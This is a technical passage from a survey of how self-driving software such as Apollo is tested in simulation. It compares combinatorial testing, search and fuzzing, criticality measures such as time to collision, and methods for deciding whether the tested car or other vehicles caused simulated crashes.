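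On the first braking system, the pairwise tests found four of the five kinds of crash but missed the most obvious one, running into the vehicle ahead. The three-way tests found it twice in 21,418 tests. The search found it in two of its ten runs, and random testing in one. On the second system, the pairwise tests found all five kinds, including a frontal crash with the second pedestrian that neither the search nor random testing found in more than 9,000 tests each. The three-way tests found that crash 286 times, or once in 75 tests. At that rate, random testing should have found it many times, so random and three-way testing evidently draw very different cases from the same list.

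The search produced many more failures. On the first system it averaged about 198 failed tests per run, compared with 36 for the pairwise tests and 39 for random testing. Most of those failures were collisions with the first pedestrian, who was easy to hit. Klück and colleagues suggest that combinatorial testing may suit the final assessment of a finished product, while search may suit finding faults quickly during development.

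The coverage figures weaken the case for testing only pairs. Random testing already covered about 80% of all pairs, and the search covered about 75%. The pairwise tests covered every pair but only 42% of the triples.

### Combining features, then aiming a vehicle

A purely combinatorial test specifies which features are present but leaves distances and timing to chance. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) first combines features and then adjusts the traffic until something goes wrong. Two members of that team, Changwen Li and Rongjie Yan, later developed CCTest with Sifakis.

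ComOpT's simplest example has three features. The weather is sunny, rainy or cloudy, the road is straight or a T-junction, and the ego vehicle drives straight on, turns left or makes a U-turn. A constraint rules out left turns on a straight road, leaving 15 possible combinations and 20 pairs of values. ComOpT uses an optimisation program to choose each new combination so that it adds as many uncovered pairs as possible. After a sunny drive along a straight road, it chooses a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, which adds three pairs because it shares no values with the first test. Nine tests can cover all 20 pairs. That is only six fewer than testing every combination, but the difference grows quickly as the list of features gets longer.

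ComOpT then looks for a suitable place on the map. It recognises a T-junction by the angles between its roads, which should be close to 180, 90 and 90 degrees. It picks a starting lane and a destination that allow the required manoeuvre, and draws the remaining values from set ranges. "Cloudy", for example, means a cloud cover between 0.3 and 1.

If the resulting run shows nothing wrong, ComOpT adds another vehicle. It summarises the run as a sequence of manoeuvres, such as following a lane, changing to the right and following the new lane, and picks points along the ego vehicle's path where a collision could occur. For example, if the ego vehicle crosses into the right lane after 6 seconds, a vehicle driving at 10 m/s in that lane should start about 60 m before the crossing point to meet it there. ComOpT then adjusts the start, aiming for the new vehicle to reach the point slightly before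 the ego vehicle, so that the ego vehicle runs into it. It moves the start farther back if the new vehicle passes the point long before the ego vehicle arrives, and closer if it arrives much later.

When the ego vehicle responds with a new sequence of manoeuvres, for example by changing to the left lane instead, ComOpT stores the case and builds on it. If the sequence is already known, ComOpT doesn't explore the case further. It follows the same rule as the fuzzer, but measures novelty by manoeuvres.

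Li, Cheng and colleagues used ComOpT to test Apollo 6.0 on 15 combinations of features, each placed in three ways. Of these 45 runs, 39 showed some problem, but only five were dangerous, meaning a collision or a very close approach. Covering combinations alone therefore found mostly poor driving, such as uncomfortable acceleration. Adjusting the traffic to aim a vehicle at the car found most of the danger, with 130 dangerous runs among 273 variations.

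Apollo's serious driving errors included failing to make simple right turns because it did not first change into the correct lane, and running red lights when it still had room to stop. ComOpT won a 2021 testing competition run by the engineering association IEEE, against more than 110 teams. Like other methods that aim vehicles at the ego vehicle, ComOpT does not check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash.

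### What a coverage figure leaves out

Coverage does not rank test cases by difficulty. A merge with the arriving vehicle 300 m away can cover a pair of features just as well as one with the vehicle 60 m away, but even a careless driver would pass the 300 m test. BehAVExplor's distance measure has the same problem, because an unusual run is not necessarily hard. A driving system could pass a suite that covers every pair without ever having to choose between waiting and going.

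Distances are also a problem for combinatorial testing because it needs a short list of values for each feature. If the arriving vehicle's distance at the yield sign can only be 40, 80, 120 or 160 m, the tests miss Apollo's crash at 90 m, and covering triples instead of pairs, or even running every combination, would still miss it. A fuzzer can reach 90 m because it changes distances freely, and it would probably store both the run where Apollo waits and the run where it goes. But searching only for novelty would not direct it to the distances between those two runs, where the crash is.

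Coverage of 100% means only that everything on the tester's own list was covered. Klück and colleagues left road layouts and traffic infrastructure out of their ontology, so their complete coverage of triples does not extend to bends or junctions. With fuzzing, nobody knows how many behaviours or kinds of failure exist, so the 16 kinds BehAVExplor found may be most of what exists in those four situations or only a small part.

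Both methods also assume that results are repeatable. If a driving system behaves differently when it meets the same case again, passing a combination once doesn't show that it will pass every time. Li, Sifakis and colleagues point out that many driving systems don't meet this assumption.

### Covering the roads, calculating the distances

Combinatorial testing works well when the choices are few and distinct, such as junction types, but poorly when they are continuous, such as distances. Calculation has the opposite strengths, so Li, Sifakis and colleagues propose splitting coverage into two problems. The tester first works through the road layouts and traffic patterns, then selects the most critical speeds and distances within each one.

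Random routes cover layouts poorly. CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts in total, so a car on random routes would seldom meet one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe two systematic ways to list layouts. One combines the concepts in an ontology, as Li, Tao and Wotawa do. The other assumes that any layout is made up of a limited set of basic ones, so that covering those covers the rest.

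For the merge from a standstill, a combinatorial list might combine main-road speed limits of 50, 80 and 100 km/h with gaps of 40, 80, 120 and 160 m. With Apollo's braking, the smallest safe gap is about 28 m at 50 km/h, 59.5 m at 80 km/h and 87 m at 100 km/h. On the slowest road, every gap in the list is safe, so the list could not test whether Apollo pulls out when it should wait. On the other two roads, the closest gap in the list is 7 m or more from the smallest safe gap. A hybrid method would calculate the smallest safe gap for each road and place cases just above and just below it.

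Even this hybrid could miss Apollo's crash on the 80 km/h road, which happened at a gap about 30 m longer than the calculated one. Apollo would probably have waited at both 55 m and 65 m. The crash happens at the gap where Apollo switches from waiting to going, which depends on the driving system, so a tester can't calculate it from the map and the braking function.

*Ontology-based adaptive testing for automated driving functions using data mining techniques* (2019) describes another hybrid, which generates scenarios from an ontology and uses them to identify criticality margins, with real hardware connected to the simulation. Klück and colleagues started each genetic search from a population that contained every value on their list at least once, but the search still concentrated on the pedestrian who was easy to hit, and its later generations covered fewer pairs than random testing. A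 broad starting population is therefore not enough if only the score guides the search from then on. BehAVExplor's results suggest that the search has to keep rewarding variety while it runs.

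## How the difficulty of a test is measured

Calculation, search and drivable areas all depend on a criticality order, a ranking of test cases by how hard they are. CCTest and the drivable area rank cases by what the car can still do in the situation, while a search for crashes ranks them by how close the car came to crashing.

The two rankings can place the same test differently, because the score of a run depends on what the car does. Suppose Apollo approaches the yield-sign crossing at 5 m/s and the arriving vehicle is 100 m away. Apollo has the same options whether it goes or waits. If it goes, the arriving vehicle enters the critical zone 0.7 seconds after Apollo leaves it. If it waits, the two cars are never on course to collide.

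In July 2025, Li and colleagues sorted criticality orders by whether they apply to the starting state alone, the test case (which includes what the surrounding vehicles will do), or the finished run.

### Ranking starting states

If each surrounding vehicle has its own driving system, the tester doesn't know in advance what those vehicles will do, so can rank only the starting states by difficulty.

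The simplest measure is traffic density, calculated from the average distance between the ego vehicle and the others or from the gaps between successive vehicles in a lane. Li and colleagues point out that crowded traffic is often slow, so higher density can reduce the danger.

A second measure uses time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles collide if both continue as predicted, usually at their present speeds. The worst time to collision is the shortest such time over everything the two vehicles could do:

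WTTC = min { *t* ≥ 0 : *p*₁(*t*) = *p*₂(*t*) for some possible movements *p*₁ and *p*₂ }.

Two cars that drive side by side at the same speed have an infinite time to collision (TTC). If they are 1.5 m apart and each can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², they could touch after about 0.6 seconds, which is their worst time to collision. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a measure that overestimates danger in this way catches every critical situation but also flags many harmless ones.

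A third measure is the share of possible futures that are safe:

number of safe scenarios / number of possible scenarios.

Testers can't run every possible future, so they usually estimate the share that avoid a crash by choosing random actions at each time step. The estimate can miss rare safe futures. Suppose the ego vehicle can brake, hold its speed or accelerate at each of ten steps, and only braking at every step avoids a crash. A random sample of 1,000 of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences would miss the safe one about 98% of the time. Calculating which positions the vehicle can reach avoids sampling but relies on simplified models of how cars move.

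### Scoring the finished run

A surrogate safety measure is a number that stands in for the risk of a crash. Three are common:

- Time to collision. For a car following another at distance *d*, TTC = *d*/(*v*₁ − *v*₂), where *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind. If that car is not the faster one, TTC is infinite.
- Post-encroachment time. PET = *t*(second vehicle enters) − *t*(first vehicle leaves), where both times refer to the critical zone. In the crossing above, PET was 0.7 seconds when Apollo went first.
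- Deceleration rate to avoid a crash. If the car ahead keeps its speed, DRAC = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)²/(2*d*). This is the steady braking that would just prevent contact.

Time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) suit different situations. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* rates TTC as useful when one car follows another but much less valid at intersections. If two cars on crossing routes will miss each other by a tenth of a second, their TTC is infinite because no collision is predicted. PET would capture the near miss, but it can only be measured afterward.

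TTC and DRAC change from moment to moment, so the tester also has to reduce a whole run to one value. Taking the lowest TTC ignores how long the danger lasted. Some methods instead count the seconds during which TTC was below a threshold, and others also account for how far below it was. The review concludes that nobody can yet name a single best way to combine the values, because the choice depends on the measure and its use.

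### Braking for a stopped car

A surrogate measure can mislead. For example, if Apollo is travelling at 10 m/s and a stopped car is 16 m ahead, Apollo hits the car, because it needs 17.3 m to stop from that speed. But the steady braking it needs to avoid the crash is 10²/(2 × 16) = 3.1 m/s², and its code allows up to 6 m/s², so by this measure it seems to have almost half its braking in reserve.

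DRAC assumes that the car brakes at a constant rate. Apollo's braking starts at zero and can increase by at most 4 m/s² every second. It peaks at about 5.2 m/s² after 1.3 seconds, when the car has covered 11.5 m and is moving at 6.7 m/s. The braking then decreases by 2 m/s² every second, and the car would need almost 6 m more to stop. It therefore hits an obstacle at 16 m at about 9 km/h. If Apollo built up to 6 m/s² and held it until the car stopped, it would need about 15.3 m and avoid the crash. The slow build-up uses most of the apparent reserve, and the gradual release uses the rest.

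Lowering the DRAC threshold would not solve the problem, because the right threshold changes with speed. Each row below gives the shortest distance at which Apollo can still stop behind a stationary car, and the last two columns give the surrogate measures at that distance.

| Speed | Stopping distance | DRAC | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 2.0 m/s² | 1.2 s |
| 10 m/s | 17.3 m | 2.9 m/s² | 1.7 s |
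| 15 m/s | 31.7 m | 3.5 m/s² | 2.1 s |
| 20 m/s | 50.0 m | 4.0 m/s² | 2.5 s |

A tester who accepts only cases with a DRAC below 3 m/s² would accept an obstacle 5 m away at 5 m/s (2.5 m/s²), although Apollo must crash, and reject one 55 m away at 20 m/s (3.6 m/s²), which Apollo can handle. Requiring a TTC of at least 2 seconds causes the same problem. It would reject an obstacle 8 m away at 5 m/s (1.6 seconds), although Apollo has room to stop, and accept one 45 m away at 20 m/s (2.25 seconds), where it does not.

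A measure of difficulty should use the car's real braking. One existing measure divides the distance to the obstacle by the shortest stopping distance, *v*²/(2*b*), where *b* is the car's maximum braking. For Apollo this gives 16/8.3 = 1.9, which implies that it has almost twice the distance it needs to stop. Dividing instead by the braking function B(*v*), the distance the car really takes to stop, gives 16/17.3 = 0.92, which correctly shows that Apollo can't stop in time.

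*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* likewise advises testers to interpret TTC relative to the car's abilities, either by adjusting the threshold or by using a measure such as time to manoeuvre, the latest moment at which braking or steering would still prevent the collision. Apollo could wait 0.77 seconds before braking if it could brake at a steady 6 m/s², but with its actual braking it has no time left. A surrogate measure that includes the car's real braking gives much the same information about the starting state as CCTest's condition for caution, B(*v*ₑ) ≤ *x*ₑ.

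The score of a finished run still depends on how the car drove. Suppose another car, whose brakes respond at once, faces the same obstacle at 16 m. Its lowest TTC is 1.6 seconds if it brakes at 6 m/s², 1.3 seconds at 4 m/s², and just under 1 second at 3.5 m/s². The test case is the same each time, and the car always stops safely. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish sharply between a violation that a tester observes and a risk that the tester infers from a surrogate measure.

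### Ranking cases by their safe policies

In their July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues define difficulty through the set of safe policies. Let *S*(*c*) be the set of all safe policies for test case *c*. If two cases share the same road and the same starting state of the ego vehicle, *c* is at least as hard as *c*′ when

*S*(*c*) ⊆ *S*(*c*′).

Any policy that is safe in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. For example, suppose Apollo again drives at 10 m/s towards a stopped car, which is 20 m ahead in one case and 30 m ahead in another. Any policy that stops Apollo within 20 m is safe in both cases. Braking more gently and stopping after 25 m is safe only in the second, so the first is strictly harder. This ranking holds whichever policy Apollo uses.

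Their January 2025 paper contains a different definition. Li and colleagues call one test case more critical than another if the existence of a safe policy for the first implies that one exists for the second. This definition can't rank two manageable cases. Apollo has a safe policy for an obstacle at 20 m and another for one at 30 m, so each case counts as more critical than the other. The definition distinguishes only manageable cases from impossible ones, such as the obstacle at 16 m. It would work better if it applied to all cars, since every car that can stop within 20 m can also stop within 30 m, while some can stop only within 30 m. But Li and colleagues state it for one ego vehicle with given abilities. The July definition therefore corrects a fault, because a method that looks for the hardest manageable case has to rank manageable cases against each other.

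The inclusion order leaves some pairs unranked. Take two cases of the yield-sign crossing, both with Apollo starting 6.1 m back at 5 m/s:

- In case A, the arriving vehicle is 85 m away and the front vehicle is stopped 20.2 m beyond the junction.
- In case B, the arriving vehicle is 140 m away and the front vehicle is stopped 10 m beyond the junction.

Accelerating hard is safe in case A but not in case B, where Apollo would leave the junction at 11.1 m/s and run into the front vehicle. Holding 5 m/s is safe in case B but not in case A, where the arriving vehicle would reach the junction about two seconds before Apollo cleared it. Neither set of safe policies contains the other, so neither case is harder. The order also can't compare a start at 5 m/s with a start at 10 m/s, or a merge with a crossing. As a result, there can be many hardest manageable cases. In 2024, Li and colleagues compared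 cases by the distances of the arriving and front vehicles, and they too described the region of safe progress as a union of rectangles, each with its own corner.

Inclusion can reverse the rule that a closer vehicle makes a harder test. In the earlier merge example, with a clear road ahead, Apollo has to let an arriving vehicle 27 m away pass. Every policy that does so safely also works for a vehicle that starts 10 m away, because the closer vehicle is farther ahead at every moment. The 27 m case is therefore harder, although the 10 m case is harder by the worst-case argument in the July paper.

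The drivable area expresses the remaining options as a number, so it can rank any two cases. If safety means only avoiding collisions and the calculation is exact, a case that is harder by inclusion never has the larger area. But a case with a smaller area is not necessarily harder by inclusion. Cases A and B demand opposite behaviour, yet the drivable area would still rank them by how much road each leaves.

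### Why testers still use surrogate measures

Surrogate measures take little computation. Calculating TTC requires only positions, speeds and a prediction of how the vehicles will move, whereas the inclusion order requires knowing every safe policy. A test car can calculate surrogate measures while driving and record only the dangerous moments, and an engineer can use them to find dangerous moments in a large database.

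Surrogate measures are also general, so testers can apply them to pedestrians, roundabouts and heavy traffic without first working out which manoeuvres are possible. Crashes are rare, so counting near misses as well gives testers a much larger sample.

The main advantage of a surrogate measure in a search is that it changes gradually, so it can guide a genetic algorithm. An optimisation program could in principle use a partial order such as inclusion, but comparing infinite sets of policies for thousands of candidate tests is impractical.

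Scores from finished runs also distinguish cases that the inclusion order treats as equal. At 10 m/s, Apollo has no safe policy with the obstacle at 16 m or at 10 m, so the two cases tie. But with its usual braking, Apollo would hit the obstacle at about 9 km/h in the first case and 28 km/h in the second. *CCFM* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic, scores its scenarios by combining the share of runs that end in a collision with the average relative speed at impact. That score is useful for studying injuries, but it rises when crashes become unavoidable, so it is a poor guide to how well a car drives.

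Using several surrogate measures adds less information than it seems to. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared the rankings produced by TTC, DRAC and other established measures. With one of its two ways of checking for possible collisions, every pair of established measures had a correlation stronger than 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. A new measure of how hard a car would have to swerve had correlations below 0.15 with TTC, DRAC and the time gap to the car ahead. The study covered objects that perception systems had missed or wrongly detected, so the figures may differ for simulated tests. The result fits the stopping example, where DRAC is 3.1 m/s² whether the next lane is empty or full, but the drivable area would be much larger with the lane empty.

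### Sorting tests into three levels

Testers who want to compare whole collections of tests need a common scale. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose three levels of difficulty:

| | Level 1: benign | Level 2: conflict-prone | Level 3: safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 5 s or more | 2 to 5 s | under 2 s |
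| Smallest gap | 20 m or more | 10 to 20 m | under 10 m |
| Moving road users | up to 3 | 4 to 8 | 9 or more |
| Points of conflict | none | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |

At level 1, a time gap of at least 2 seconds can replace the 20 m. The lowest time to collision (TTC) or smallest gap during the scenario determines the level. The tester then raises the level by one if at least two adverse conditions coincide, such as darkness and heavy rain, or if a baseline driving system fails repeatedly. A collection can be said to cover a level only if it contains at least five scenarios of that level.

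The scheme is easy to apply, but its gap threshold classes some ordinary situations as safety-critical. Cars queuing 2 m apart at a red light fall below the 10 m threshold, as does a car that waits correctly at a yield sign while traffic passes a few metres in front of it.

The scheme also mixes the two ideas of difficulty. A tester can count road users and points of conflict before the run, but the lowest TTC depends on how the car drove, and the rule about baseline failures depends on how another system drove. Zhou and colleagues recommend physical measures that don't depend on the driving system, but a TTC taken from a run does depend on it.

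Researchers also disagree on the thresholds. *AgentDrive* (2026), a dataset of driving scenarios written by language models, classes an event as unsafe when the TTC falls below 0.5 seconds and as a near miss when it falls below 1 second. The three safe stops in front of the obstacle at 16 m had lowest TTCs of 1.6, 1.3 and just under 1 second. All three are safety-critical under the three-level scheme, but under *AgentDrive*'s limits the first two are safe and the third is a near miss. Zhou and colleagues ask testers to calibrate the thresholds on a reference dataset and to report how the results change when the thresholds are shifted by 10 to 20%. They describe their scheme as a conceptual tool that has not yet been validated.

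### Whether the measures predict failures

If difficulty comes from the situation, different driving systems should tend to struggle with the same tests. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. It compared several families of planners on 220 routes, five for each of 44 types of scenario, and counted a route as a success if the car completed it without any violation other than driving too slowly. Most planners did relatively well when another car cut in on a highway or when they had to merge into slow traffic. Most struggled with accidents and construction sites blocking the road, junctions without traffic lights, leaving a parking space and giving way to emergency vehicles.

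Success rates like these also measure difficulty, much like judging how hard an exam question is by how many students get it wrong. They require no theory of safe policies, but they can't show whether a test that every system fails is hard or impossible. With five routes per type, each success rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. The agreement is also only about types of scenario, so it does not show that a merge with a gap of 85 m is harder for these planners than one with 95 m, which is the kind of difference that CCTest calculates.

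*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) comes closer to testing a calculated limit. It generates encounters from formal descriptions of what each vehicle does, and tests planners on those it classes as avoidable. In 82 such cases, a vehicle ahead brakes and the planner has to respond once it can observe the braking. Flow Planner failed in 57% of these cases, compared with 14% of the comparison runs. Diffusion Planner failed in 28%, compared with 9%. In almost all the failures, the planner collided with the braking vehicle and was at fault.

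These results show that tests can be much harder for current planners even when a collision is still avoidable, so a tester doesn't need impossible cases to find failures. The results compare only two groups of cases, so they don't show whether failures increase steadily as the calculated margin shrinks. One planner also failed about twice as often as the other on the same 82 cases. A measure based only on the situation could not predict this difference, because it would give each case the same difficulty for both planners.

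## Crashes the tested car could not have avoided

Many testing tools produce tests that no car could pass, because they reward any crash, whether or not the car could have avoided it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues want to exclude such tests. Other researchers keep at least some of them, because real drivers also put each other in situations where a crash is unavoidable.

The dispute confuses who was at fault with whether the tested car could have avoided the crash. Suppose Apollo is travelling at 10 m/s when another driver runs a stop sign and blocks its lane 25 m ahead. The other driver is at fault, but Apollo needs only 17.3 m to stop, so it should not crash. If the other car pulls out 12 m ahead, Apollo can't stop in time. Most published counts are based on fault, which is easier to judge.

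### How often the other vehicle is at fault

Huai, Chen and colleagues report the most extreme count in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. As a baseline for their own tool, they put one copy of Apollo 7.0 among vehicles that held a constant speed and ignored traffic rules and everyone else. In 240 hours, this produced 1,109 collisions. They checked each one by hand and found the other vehicle solely responsible every time. In 1,097 collisions, a vehicle ran into the back of Apollo while it was waiting at a stop line or driving normally. In the other 12, a vehicle broke a rule that Apollo had expected it to follow.

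Vehicles that never brake are bound to hit things, so this is close to a worst case. Huai and colleagues consider the baseline comparable to existing search tools, but those tools vary a great deal. In *DynNPC*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo 8.0 with four of them and a new one of their own, five times for 12 hours on each type of road. They counted four kinds of violation: colliding, touching a line the car must not cross, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. AutoFuzz is the 2021 search tool that uses a neural network to direct its search, and CRISCO builds tests from patterns in recorded traffic. The first three columns of figures are for a straight road.

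| Tool | Violations per run | Caused by Apollo | Share | Share at a crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 245.8 | 36.6 | 15% | – |
| AutoFuzz | 160.6 | 27.6 | 17% | 14% |
| CRISCO | 138.4 | 67.4 | 49% | 32% |
| BehAVExplor | 101.8 | 75.8 | 74% | 56% |
| DynNPC | 190.2 | 153.4 | 81% | 82% |

The four older tools rank in almost the opposite order by violations reported as by faults found in Apollo. AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations and BehAVExplor the fewest, but BehAVExplor found twice as many as AV-Fuzzer that Apollo caused. This advantage may come partly from the kind of failure BehAVExplor finds. In its developers' experiments, about 60% of failures were cases where the car did not reach its destination in time, and other vehicles are less often to blame for those than for collisions.

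Lu and colleagues' figure for AV-Fuzzer seems to contradict Guanpeng Li and colleagues, who reviewed the tool's crashes in 2020 and judged all of them avoidable, but both results may be right. Li and colleagues counted only crashes in which Apollo hit a vehicle ahead or failed to yield, which leaves out every crash in which a vehicle hit Apollo from behind. Lu and colleagues started from all violations and tested a much newer version of Apollo.

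The simulator can also make crashes unavoidable. Huai and colleagues point out that in the simulator several earlier tools depend on, a vehicle told to go from 5 to 10 m/s changes speed instantly. If a vehicle ahead can also slow down instantly, even a car that kept a proper distance may hit it.

Raw crash counts also include many repeats. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) reports that most of the collisions in 100 consecutive steps of an AV-Fuzzer search were of one type. Confirmation from developers that a failure is a bug is better evidence than the number of crashes, but it takes time. When Kim, Jeon and colleagues published DriveFuzz, developers had confirmed 10 of the 34 bugs it found and were still reviewing the rest.

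### A public benchmark, checked crash by crash

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public benchmark that ranks driving systems by a single score. The tested car follows a set route through a simulated town among 100 to 200 background vehicles, which CARLA's built-in driving system controls. At certain points on the route, the benchmark sets off a prepared hazard. The ten types of hazard were chosen from a list of 37 situations that lead to real crashes.

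Li, Sifakis and colleagues took the four end-to-end systems they had tested with CCTest and ran them on 120 routes in the Leaderboard. They examined the accidents by hand and counted 104 in ordinary traffic, away from the prepared hazards. Background vehicles caused 25 of these (24%).

The Leaderboard's score does not make this distinction. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each incident. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score. A collision with another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6, a collision with a fixed object by 0.65, a missed red light by 0.7 and a missed stop sign by 0.8. A car that finishes its route therefore scores 60 if its only incident is being hit in the side by a driver who ran a red light, and 70 if its only incident is running a red light itself.

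Blame changes the picture of individual systems too. Transfuser came second in most of the rankings, but it caused 37 of the accidents in ordinary traffic, while each of the other three systems caused 14. (LMDrive's 14 are less impressive than they look, because on three of the four sets of routes it completed only between 24% and 54% of the distance.)

Li and colleagues classed five of the ten hazards as manageable, including a vehicle ahead that brakes and a left turn across oncoming traffic. The other five involve something abnormal: a damaged road, a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, a cyclist doing the same, and two junctions where traffic from conflicting directions gets a green light at once. Li and colleagues say the car may be unable to pass these tests, and note that a pedestrian moving at constant speed can run into the side of the car.

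The results suggest that many of these abnormal tests were manageable. The damaged road came up 404 times without an accident. On one set of routes with 116 pedestrian crossings, MILE had an accident in 55, while InterFuser had four and Transfuser two. The pedestrian appears at least 12 m ahead, and even a car with Apollo's gradual braking would stop in about 9 m from MILE's top speed of 6.5 m/s. So most of MILE's accidents there look like its own failures, although the pedestrian was breaking the rules.

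The Leaderboard also missed dangers that CCTest found. It recorded no accidents at merges for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, and none at junctions with priority signs for InterFuser or LMDrive. CCTest produced accidents in both situations with all four systems. For example, it had InterFuser approach a merge at 4 m/s with the arriving vehicle 7.5 m away, a gap larger than the calculated minimum of 4.2 m. In 64 of 65 runs with at least 40 m of clear road beyond the merge, the arriving vehicle ran into the tested car. The Leaderboard's vehicles start from rest at random positions, so they rarely reach a junction when the decision to go is a close one.

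CCTest also missed some failures. InterFuser and MILE did well in its traffic-light tests, which begin as the light turns yellow, when driving on is often correct. Further checks showed that both systems also drive through lights that are already red. The Leaderboard detected this, as well as cars ignoring stop signs or leaving the road on sharp bends. It also detected InterFuser stopping in the middle of the road at red lights and waiting there through several light cycles.

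Li and colleagues developed CCTest, so they are not neutral judges. They also used version 1.0 of the Leaderboard, because the developers of the four systems had done so. Removing the 25 accidents caused by background vehicles would make the scores fairer, but the Leaderboard would still leave out the same dangers, such as difficult merges.

### Making the other cars drive properly

One way to avoid unfair crashes is to let the tested software drive every vehicle. Huai and colleagues' tool, DoppelTest, runs up to five copies of Apollo in one scenario, without an external simulator. A coordinating program reads each car's position and speed and passes them to the other copies of Apollo as if their sensors had detected the car. A genetic search varies the number of cars, their routes and starting times, the pedestrians and the traffic lights. It favours scenarios in which road users come close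 together, their routes cross, the cars have to make many different decisions, and violations occur.

Huai and colleagues reason that if only copies of Apollo are involved and something goes wrong, at least one of them must have driven badly. They found 165 violations in 240 hours. They set aside 42 collisions with pedestrians and sorted the other 123 violations into eight types of bug. In the largest group, with 41 cases, Apollo failed to react when another road user suddenly changed direction. In another 33 cases, Apollo rolled slowly through a stop sign.

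Some of these failures would be hard to script. In one, three cars were all running Apollo. The first pulled across the centre line to pass a stopped car, then halted there to let an oncoming car by. The oncoming car treated it as an obstacle, pulled out to go around it and got stuck too. The first car then moved back into its own lane and hit the car it had been passing, which had started moving again.

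However, every vehicle in DoppelTest shares Apollo's assumptions, so the method can't show what happens when another driver does not. In one of the 12 baseline crashes that were not rear-end collisions, Apollo expected a vehicle to stop at a stop sign, but it turned right without slowing down. A copy of Apollo would at least have slowed almost to a halt. DoppelTest also bypasses perception, and its pedestrians still follow fixed paths. The number of crashes also overstates their variety, since the 52 DoppelTest accidents discussed earlier reduced to four distinct cases.

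In DynNPC, Lu and colleagues control the surrounding vehicles with rules instead of a full driving system. Whenever a vehicle finishes a manoeuvre, it chooses the next one based on what Apollo is doing. It must obey traffic lights and speed limits, signal before changing lanes, and keep at least 30 m away when it moves in front of Apollo or brakes ahead of it. Within these limits, it may yield, overtake or drive aggressively.

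About a fifth of the violations were still not Apollo's fault, partly because a fixed minimum distance of 30 m is not always enough. If Apollo is travelling at 20 m/s and a vehicle moves in 30 m ahead at 5 m/s, Apollo closes 31.7 m on it while slowing to the same speed, so Apollo will crash unless it can steer away. A minimum distance based on Apollo's speed and braking would rule out this case.

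Stricter rules for the other vehicles can reduce the number of violations that tests find. When Lu and colleagues made every vehicle on the straight road drive aggressively, Apollo had 291 violations per run, almost twice as many as with mixed driving styles. Its share of the blame fell from 81% to 69%, so a tester would have more unfair crashes to sort out. But the extra violations were mostly repeats, and the mixed traffic exposed more kinds of fault.

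### Deciding who was to blame

Testers who don't control the traffic this tightly have to assign blame afterwards. Under the simplest rule, the car whose front end hit the other is at fault. This rule would have cleared Apollo of blame for the 1,097 rear-end collisions without manual checking.

The rule can wrongly blame the ego vehicle or wrongly clear it. If a vehicle swerves in just ahead, the ego vehicle may hit it despite braking at once, and the rule would still blame the ego vehicle. The rule would also clear InterFuser of the merge crashes, which Li, Sifakis and colleagues could count against InterFuser because it was driving both cars.

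Language models can take more of the circumstances into account. DiaVio, a tool published in 2024, uses one to diagnose violations in simulated tests, and Lu and colleagues used it to help decide which violations Apollo had caused. They also used a second tool, ACAV, to trace the causes of each collision to a component of Apollo, and examined the other kinds of violation by hand. The shares in the table above still depend partly on a language model's judgement.

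*A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes a related attempt to use language models to write legal explanations of real self-driving accidents. The researchers found limitations and proposed adapting the models to the subject and improving how they reason about context. Better legal reasoning would help determine fault, but calculating from distances, speeds and braking is a more reliable way to find out whether the car could have stopped.

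A simulator also lets testers rerun a crash with one thing changed. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses such reruns to find which message between a driving system's components led to a violation. On a benchmark of real bugs, the method identified the right component and message every time. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also looks for the fault inside the software.

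Experts can disagree about this last step. Huai and colleagues found that Apollo 7.0 sometimes stopped on top of the stop line at a red light and then drove on. They blamed the planner, which looks for signals only beyond the front of the car. Lu and colleagues saw Apollo 8.0 do much the same and blamed perception for failing to keep detecting the light. These may be two different bugs, but Huai and colleagues had bypassed perception, so a camera fault can't have caused the one they found.

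### Why test what other drivers do wrong

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Tests limited to people who follow the rules would leave out that situation. Huai and colleagues set aside their 42 pedestrian collisions because in each one the pedestrian had walked into a slow-moving car that had right of way. That is a reasonable way to assign fault, but most people would still want the car to stop if it could.

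Abnormal events can also expose ordinary bugs. In one of Lu and colleagues' scenarios, two other vehicles collided and stopped ahead of Apollo. Apollo perceived them as one large obstacle in the next lane and drove into the one in its own lane. Guanpeng Li and colleagues had found the same mistake in Apollo 3.5. The two vehicles were at fault for their own crash, but Apollo made the perception error, which could matter whenever two vehicles stand side by side.

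Even a crash that no driver could prevent can show how well a car limits the damage. In the earlier example of a stopped car 16 m ahead, Apollo slows from 36 km/h to about 9 km/h before it hits. A car that didn't brake would hit with about 16 times the energy, but a pass-or-fail test would count both as failures.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues accept much of this. They think tests with abnormal events can help show what a driving system would need to avoid as many accidents as possible, especially in cities. Their July 2025 paper covers only nominal conditions because they think other conditions need different techniques. Lu and colleagues likewise expect a driving system to cope with drivers who break the rules, but not with physically impossible behaviour.

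The strongest reason to keep unavoidable crashes out of a score is that counting them can reward developers for making a car more dangerous. To reduce the 1,097 rear-end collisions by changing Apollo, a developer would have to make it stop less readily at stop lines.

### Reporting the two kinds of test separately

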